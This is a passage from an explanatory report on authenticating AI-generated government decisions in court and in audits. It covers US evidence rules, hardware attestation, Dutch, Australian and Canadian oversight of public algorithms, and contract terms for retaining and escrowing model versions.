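Certificates failed in two other cases. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), the court held that data about a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that had collected it. *United States v. Gogic* (2025) involved spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. It was the only one of the 19 cases in which AI was used to create the evidence. The court refused to admit the spreadsheets as a whole because the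 government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's Reporter, later noted in a memo that the court in *Gogic* had arguably confused reliability with authenticity. The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) invites this confusion, because under it a party shows what a record is by showing that the system that produced it is accurate. Edward Imwinkelried, another professor, has called for the rule's repeal for this reason. The committee agreed that the rule was an "odd fit" but kept it, partly because the authentication of other machine records might depend on it. A contractor's certificate should therefore cover both where the attestation came from and why the process is accurate.

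### A certificate for the refusal of 3 March

Several people could sign a certificate, but each knows only part of what happened:

| Signer | What the signer could certify | What the signer might not know |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's records officer | The agency kept the record as part of its ordinary work | How attestation works |
| The contractor's engineer | How the server loaded the model and signed its output | Whether somebody had stolen the hardware's key |
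| An employee of the chip maker | How the processor creates and protects its keys | What happened to this server |
| An independent expert | The signatures and hashes are valid | Who entered the server room |

The contractor would probably choose its own engineer to sign the certificate, although the contractor has an interest in the result. A legal treatise quoted in the Texas essay advises that the certificate show the signer's expertise if judging the system's accuracy takes specialised knowledge, as it does for attestation.

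LexBlog describes a simpler certificate, for a computer's record that somebody had connected a USB device. It would explain how the operating system records the connection, why the process is accurate and how the printout reflects the stored record. A certificate for the refusal could follow the same pattern with six statements:

1. The engineer's training, and her work on this server.
2. How the processor measured the software when it started, and how that software checked the weights against the hash that the agency approved in January.
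3. How the software hashed the input and the recommendation and tied both to the attestation.
4. Which program she used to verify the record, on what date, and whether it checked for revoked certificates.
5. What tests support the accuracy of the process, such as a trial in which she loaded the wrong weights and the check failed.
6. How she produced the attached printout from the stored record.

She could make the third statement only if the product recorded those hashes, which Cohere's documented certificates, for example, do not.

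### Objections, and what an expert would explain

The woman's lawyer could object that the engineer is not qualified to vouch for hardware that another company designed. The lawyer could also cite TEE.fail and point out that the contractor had enough physical access to steal the signing key. If published research were the only support for the theory that the key was stolen, the judge would probably still admit the record and let the jury decide how much to believe. A maintenance log showing an unexplained visit to the server in February would make that theory much stronger.

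In a criminal case, the defendant also has a constitutional right to confront opposing witnesses. Capra told the committee that every federal circuit had rejected confrontation challenges to the similar certificates used for business records, but he limited his point to certificates that only authenticate an existing record. An engineer who interprets the measurement and concludes that version 2.3 ran may be doing more than authenticating a record, so a prosecutor would be safer calling the engineer to testify.

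An expert witness would first need to explain to the jury where the signing key came from, how its certificate leads back to the processor's maker, and what someone who stole the key could do with it. She should also say whether the maker had revoked the key by March.

She would then tell the jury who approved the reference value and how that person knew what the software did. If the server fetched the weights after the measurement, she must show that the measured software checked them before using them. She would also have to identify the processor and the GPU, explain what connected their attestations, and tell the jury who could open the machine.

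Expert testimony must meet a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the contractor must show that the expert's testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. A court might therefore admit a certified record despite a weakness in the hardware, but could exclude the expert's opinion about that record because of the same weakness.

### Authentic output and unreliable advice

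Attestation is evidence of authenticity, meaning that a particular system produced a particular output. Reliability is a separate question of whether the output should be believed. If later tests showed that version 2.3 wrongly recommends refusing three in ten people with spinal injuries, the attestation of 3 March would still prove that this version had advised on the woman's claim. Equally, excellent test results for version 2.3 would not help the contractor if a clerk had typed the recommendation.

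Which issue matters depends on why a party offers the output. In the lawsuit against the contractor, the recommendation is evidence of which model ran, so it does not have to be correct. If the government instead prosecuted the woman for fraud and offered the model's conclusion that her symptoms do not match her scans, the prosecutor would want the jury to accept that conclusion as true. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would establish at most where the conclusion came from, and the committee's note to that rule confirms that the defence could still object that the conclusion is unreliable.

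### Proposed Rule 707

If a doctor relied on the model in her testimony, the judge would test her methods under Rule 702. The law is less clear when an official with no expertise produces the printout. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin finds no rule that squarely prevents this, and he proposes using the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee considers that rule a poor fit because it exists to protect cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

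The committee's answer is Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. A revised version from May 2026 refers to artificial intelligence instead, defined to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. If the evidence would count as expert opinion coming from a human, the party offering it would have to establish that it:

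- helps the judge or jury
- has a sufficient basis in facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies them reliably to the case at hand

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

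Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An agency with only a printout would struggle on both points. The note also lists representative training data, validation in similar circumstances and independent evaluation, and an attestation supplies none of these.

According to the draft note, evidence that satisfies Rule 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), because reliability is the higher standard. This makes sense when the parties agree which system produced the output. But if they dispute whether another model was substituted for version 2.3, studies of version 2.3 cannot show that it produced the output.

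The attestation itself would probably fall outside Rule 707, because hashing and signing are ordinary computing. When no expert testifies about such a record, the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9) may be the only check on its reliability, which is why the Texas essay suggests keeping that requirement for now.

### The objections and the delay

The committee received 59 written comments on the 2025 version. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice warned that the rule could cover geolocation data and surveillance footage. It also reports fears that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that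 the rule would encourage unreliable evidence by giving parties a way to offer it. According to testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), Rule 702's vocabulary was written for human experts and does not suit models.

In May 2025 the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing Rule 707. A year later its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the department would prefer to have no such rule. She was concerned that it would cover many technologies that combine AI with other software and are already common in court. She also argued that judges could already require experts, and that the problem of AI evidence without experts had yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from an AI tool's conclusions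 about the relationships those contents reveal.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comments on the revised rule until it had consulted technical experts and practising lawyers. The Texas essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect.

The expert panels met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split. The panels also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned about deepfake evidence. However, only 15 of 931 judges in an earlier survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

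Under draft Rule 901(c), a party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, even if the item had a Rule 902(13) certificate. This might help the woman if she had evidence that a cheaper model wrote the recommendation and somebody passed it off as version 2.3's. The draft rule would not apply if a clerk had typed the false recommendation.

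Neither rule may arrive soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Disclosing the system and the prompts

Neither the certification rules nor the text of draft Rule 707 expressly requires a party to disclose the prompt. A 2026 proposal in Ontario, Canada, would require disclosure of the AI system and the prompts. In the benefit case, disclosure could reveal an instruction to count missing evidence against the claimant, while an attestation would contain at most a hash of that instruction. Disclosure and attestation work best together because a party could disclose the wrong prompt, by mistake or on purpose. An expert could check for this by hashing the disclosed prompt and comparing the result with the attested hash.

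Litigants can also seek prompts through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered that an expert's AI prompts be produced because they were part of the expert's method. The order was on hold in December 2026 while a district judge reviewed it, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

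The law firm also describes a Texas state case over a fatal explosion in 2020. An expert for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

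## What public auditors can obtain

A court can order a party to hand over its prompts only if somebody kept them. A public auditor can examine the system while it is still running, before anyone has appealed. But auditors mostly see what the agency holds, and an agency that buys its model from a contractor may hold very little.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, published an audit of nine algorithms that public bodies were using. The test framework came from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT management, with ethical questions running through all four. According to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report in Dutch, an algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one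 important element. Three passed and six failed:

| Use of the algorithm | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Passed | – |
| Finding addresses for traffic fines | Passed | – |
| Alerting councils to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | – |
| Pandemic aid for businesses | Failed | Control over access and changes |
| Housing benefit | Failed | Control over access and changes |
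| State pension applications | Failed | Control over access and changes |
| Forecasting where crime will occur | Failed | Several, including no check for bias |
| Searching for a foreign national's earlier registration | Failed | Several, including a poor outsourcing agreement |
| Quality of passport photographs | Failed | Several, including a poor outsourcing agreement |

Seven of the nine systems were technically simple, including all three that passed and four of the six that failed. None of the nine combined automatic decisions with complex technology, so a language model that helps decide benefit claims would probably be harder to audit than any of them.

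The Court chose algorithms that it thought agencies were likely to misuse, so these results do not give a failure rate for the whole government. It also rated risks, not individual decisions, and a failed test did not mean that anybody had tampered with an algorithm.

Weak access control makes it harder to prove which version of an algorithm ran. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The bodies responsible for pandemic aid, housing benefit and pensions also knew too little about who could change the algorithm. Such an office could produce the approved rules for a claim it decided in March, but without a reliable log of changes, it could not rule out that an employee had temporarily altered them.

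The housing-benefit rules are part of a system that calculates €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to the Dutch government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The agency that ran the pandemic aid scheme submitted interim adjustments of the algorithm to the ministry, so a second body knew about them. This was a useful safeguard, but an employee who made an unauthorised change would presumably not have reported it.

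The auditors also looked for people who had dropped out of the process. To find them, an agency has to compare what went into the algorithm with what came out. If 10,000 claims go in and 9,994 results come out, six people may never receive a decision. The Court found that organisations often skipped this comparison and assumed everything had worked if no error message appeared.

Two of the nine organisations, including the office that checks passport photographs, had outsourced both the development and the management of their algorithms. Algemene Rekenkamer reports that the algorithm had become a "black box" for this office because its contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about it. The office could not check whether the algorithm still worked as intended. The auditors could establish that the contract was inadequate, but they could not learn from the office's own files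 how the supplier's software currently worked.

The Court recommended that agencies put their agreements with suppliers in writing, monitor compliance continuously and protect their algorithms with effective IT controls. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that its internal auditors review IT controls in each department every year but had made no baseline measurement for the government as a whole.

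### Finding out that a system exists

An auditor must know that a system exists before she can ask which version of it ran. In October 2024 the Dutch auditors published a count of the government's AI systems. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that they found 70 departments and agencies using AI, and that 82 of the systems in use had regulatory or compliance roles. Most organisations had no more than three systems, but NL Times reports that the police had 23 and the benefits agency UWV had ten.

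In October 2025, staff at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to test how much a member of the public could find out alone. The office's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed their use of automation in the information the Act requires them to publish. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published guidelines or a policy on automated decisions. One referred to an internal policy, but the reviewers could not find it on the agency's website.

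The 17 per cent figure makes the agencies look more secretive than the evidence shows, because an agency with authority to automate decisions may never have done so, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they had. The OAIC found outside evidence that two more agencies were probably automating decisions, so four of the six known or likely users had disclosed it.

Even those four did not explain clearly how they used automation. Another agency stated publicly that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may still have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. But a person who relied on it might not think to ask how the agency had calculated her fee.

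The OAIC cites a recommendation by the royal commission on Robodebt that agencies let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that unlawfully used averaged incomes to claim debts from welfare recipients. A narrower duty is due to start on 10 December 2026. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, agencies' privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially shape, and the personal information involved. This should help a claimant learn that a program was involved, but not which version assessed her.

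### Records from Medicare's AI programme

Outsiders can also sue for records. WISeR, a programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, uses AI to assess requests for advance approval of certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the government for information about it in March 2026. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that EFF published more than 800 pages in October, and that an earlier batch showed delays and denials of care, operational chaos and reports of harm to patients. EFF campaigns for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions, so this is a critic's summary of the records.

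Such findings can justify an audit, but they do not identify the model that assessed a particular patient's request. An investigator would need the record of that run, which might exist only on a contractor's server. Suing the government may not produce a record it never received. The surest way to make these records available is to require the contractor to deliver them to the government from the start.

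### Canada's rule on released versions

Canada has set such requirements for its federal departments. In the version that applied before June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* imposed three conditions on a department that used proprietary software in an automated decision system:

1. The supplier had to deliver every released version of the software to the department, and the department had to safeguard it.
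2. The government had to retain the right to access and test the system, including every released version, when an audit, investigation or court case required it.
3. The government had to retain the right to let outside experts review and audit the software.

The first condition would have helped the Dutch passport office. It would also help in the benefit case, where an agency that had only version 2.4 in November could not test version 2.3.

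However, the directive's wording leaves gaps when applied to a language model. It covers "software components" but does not mention weights, which a vendor could describe as data. A vendor might also update a hosted model without releasing anything. The right to test belongs to the government, so a claimant would need a court or an auditor to make the agency use it.

In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed extending the duty to safeguard released versions to all software components, proprietary or not (*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time an official overrode the system. A record of overrides across thousands of claims could give an auditor some evidence, unavailable from one claimant's file, of whether officials ever disagreed with the model.

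The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The directive is a policy, not binding law, but Mondaq suggests that a department's failure to follow it could count against the department when a court considers whether a decision was reasonable.

Australia has a more technical standard for its own agencies. *Statement 7* requires them to track versions of the model, its data and its training settings, so that they can identify the state of a system when it made a decision. It also recommends that the audit log include a "commit hash", a short identifier that version-control software computes from a saved set of files. One log entry could therefore identify the prompt template, the configuration and the code together, but it would cover the weights only if the agency had included them or their hash in the set.

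However, the standard's requirement to manage versions exempts third-party software products, which it leaves to existing controls. The standard still requires agencies to capture the information behind a decision for all AI products, including some third-party tools. An agency that buys a model should settle in its contract how versions will be managed.

### Terms for a contract

The Dutch, Canadian and Australian documents suggest most of the terms that the benefit agency would need from its contractor. Hardware attestation adds two more, concerning attestation records and reference values:

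| Subject | What the contractor should have to do | What an expert could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deposit every version it uses, with the tokenizer and serving software | Repeat a decision |
| Pinned version | Serve one named version until the agency agrees to a change | Connect a date with a version |
| Notice of changes | Describe each change in advance | Look for the cause of a change in results |
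| Attestation records | Send them to the agency every day | Check them after the contractor deletes its copies |
| Reference values | Send the hashes to an outside custodian before using a version | Compare them without relying on either party |
| Audit access | Answer requests after the contract ends | Investigate late appeals |

Storing old versions of a model costs little. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. If the contractor issued a new version every month for three years, the 36 versions would need about 5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Somebody would also need suitable GPUs, but only when a case required running an old version.

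Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a vendor may refuse to give the agency its weights. Under an escrow agreement, a neutral custodian would hold them. Software escrow agreements often release the material if the vendor goes bankrupt, but that would not help a claimant while the vendor is still in business. The agreement should therefore also let a court or the audit office have the weights tested.

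The custodian must check that the deposited weights are the ones in use, since a contractor could deposit the approved model and serve a cheaper one. After the deposit, the audit office could pick 200 recent claims at random. The custodian would run them through the deposited model, using the recorded inputs and run settings, and compare the results with the agency's records. This should expose a wrong deposit or large-scale substitution.

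Pinning a version stops an honest vendor from changing the model without the agency's agreement, but it does not prove that a dishonest vendor has complied. The agency also needs a definition of "change" that covers hidden prompts and every other run setting as well as the weights. The contract could let the contractor install an urgent security fix immediately, as long as it reports the fix within a day and keeps the earlier version.

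The retention period should run from each decision, not from the start of the contract. Suppose the agency refuses its last claim on 31 December 2026, the day the contract ends, and people can challenge or audit a decision for three years. The custodian must then keep the model version used for that decision until the end of 2029. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short.

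The contract should also bind the contractor's suppliers. It should fix the price of an auditor's requests so that charges like Fujitsu's do not discourage anyone from making them.

Finally, the agency should decide in advance what happens if a record is missing. It could require an official who has not seen the recommendation to reassess the claim, with the contractor paying for the work if it lost the record. This would help a claimant more than a fine paid to the agency.

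### When the vendor retires the model

Suppose version 2.3 relied on a hosted model whose weights the agency never held, and the vendor withdrew the model in August. When the tribunal received the case file in November, it could still read any saved inputs and outputs, and its expert could check existing signatures, timestamps, attestations and proofs. If the agency had recorded a hash of the weights, the expert could identify the exact weights used but could not examine them.

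She could not re-run the claim to check the recorded text or to see whether adding a missing medical report would have changed the recommendation.

An auditor would also lose the ability to test the model. Suppose she suspects in 2028 that it was biased against claimants with back pain. If the agency kept all its records, she could compare the refusal rate for back pain with the rate for other injuries. But the two groups of claimants may also differ in age, work history or medical evidence. With the model, she could rerun each claim with only the injury changed.

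The vendor's next model is a poor substitute for the old one. If it recommended granting the claim on the same input, the agency might reconsider, but the result would not show what the old model would have done.

Retiring a model may only mean that customers can no longer use it. If the vendor has kept the weights, a court may be able to order a test, though a contract that already required one would avoid a dispute. A court order cannot recover weights that the vendor has deleted.

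A vendor that refuses to deposit its weights could agree to keep each version working until the last appeal deadline and to run it for an expert under supervision. It should also publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights before the agency uses them. At a minimum, the contract should require several months' notice before the vendor retires a version. The agency could then rerun the decisions already under appeal, with an outside witness present, and save the results. This would not help people who had yet to appeal, or an auditor with a new question in 2028.

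If the agency can't get even these terms, it could choose a model with public weights and keep its own copy. That model might give worse advice than the vendor's best one, so the agency would have to test both on real claims before deciding whether the better evidence was worth any loss in quality.
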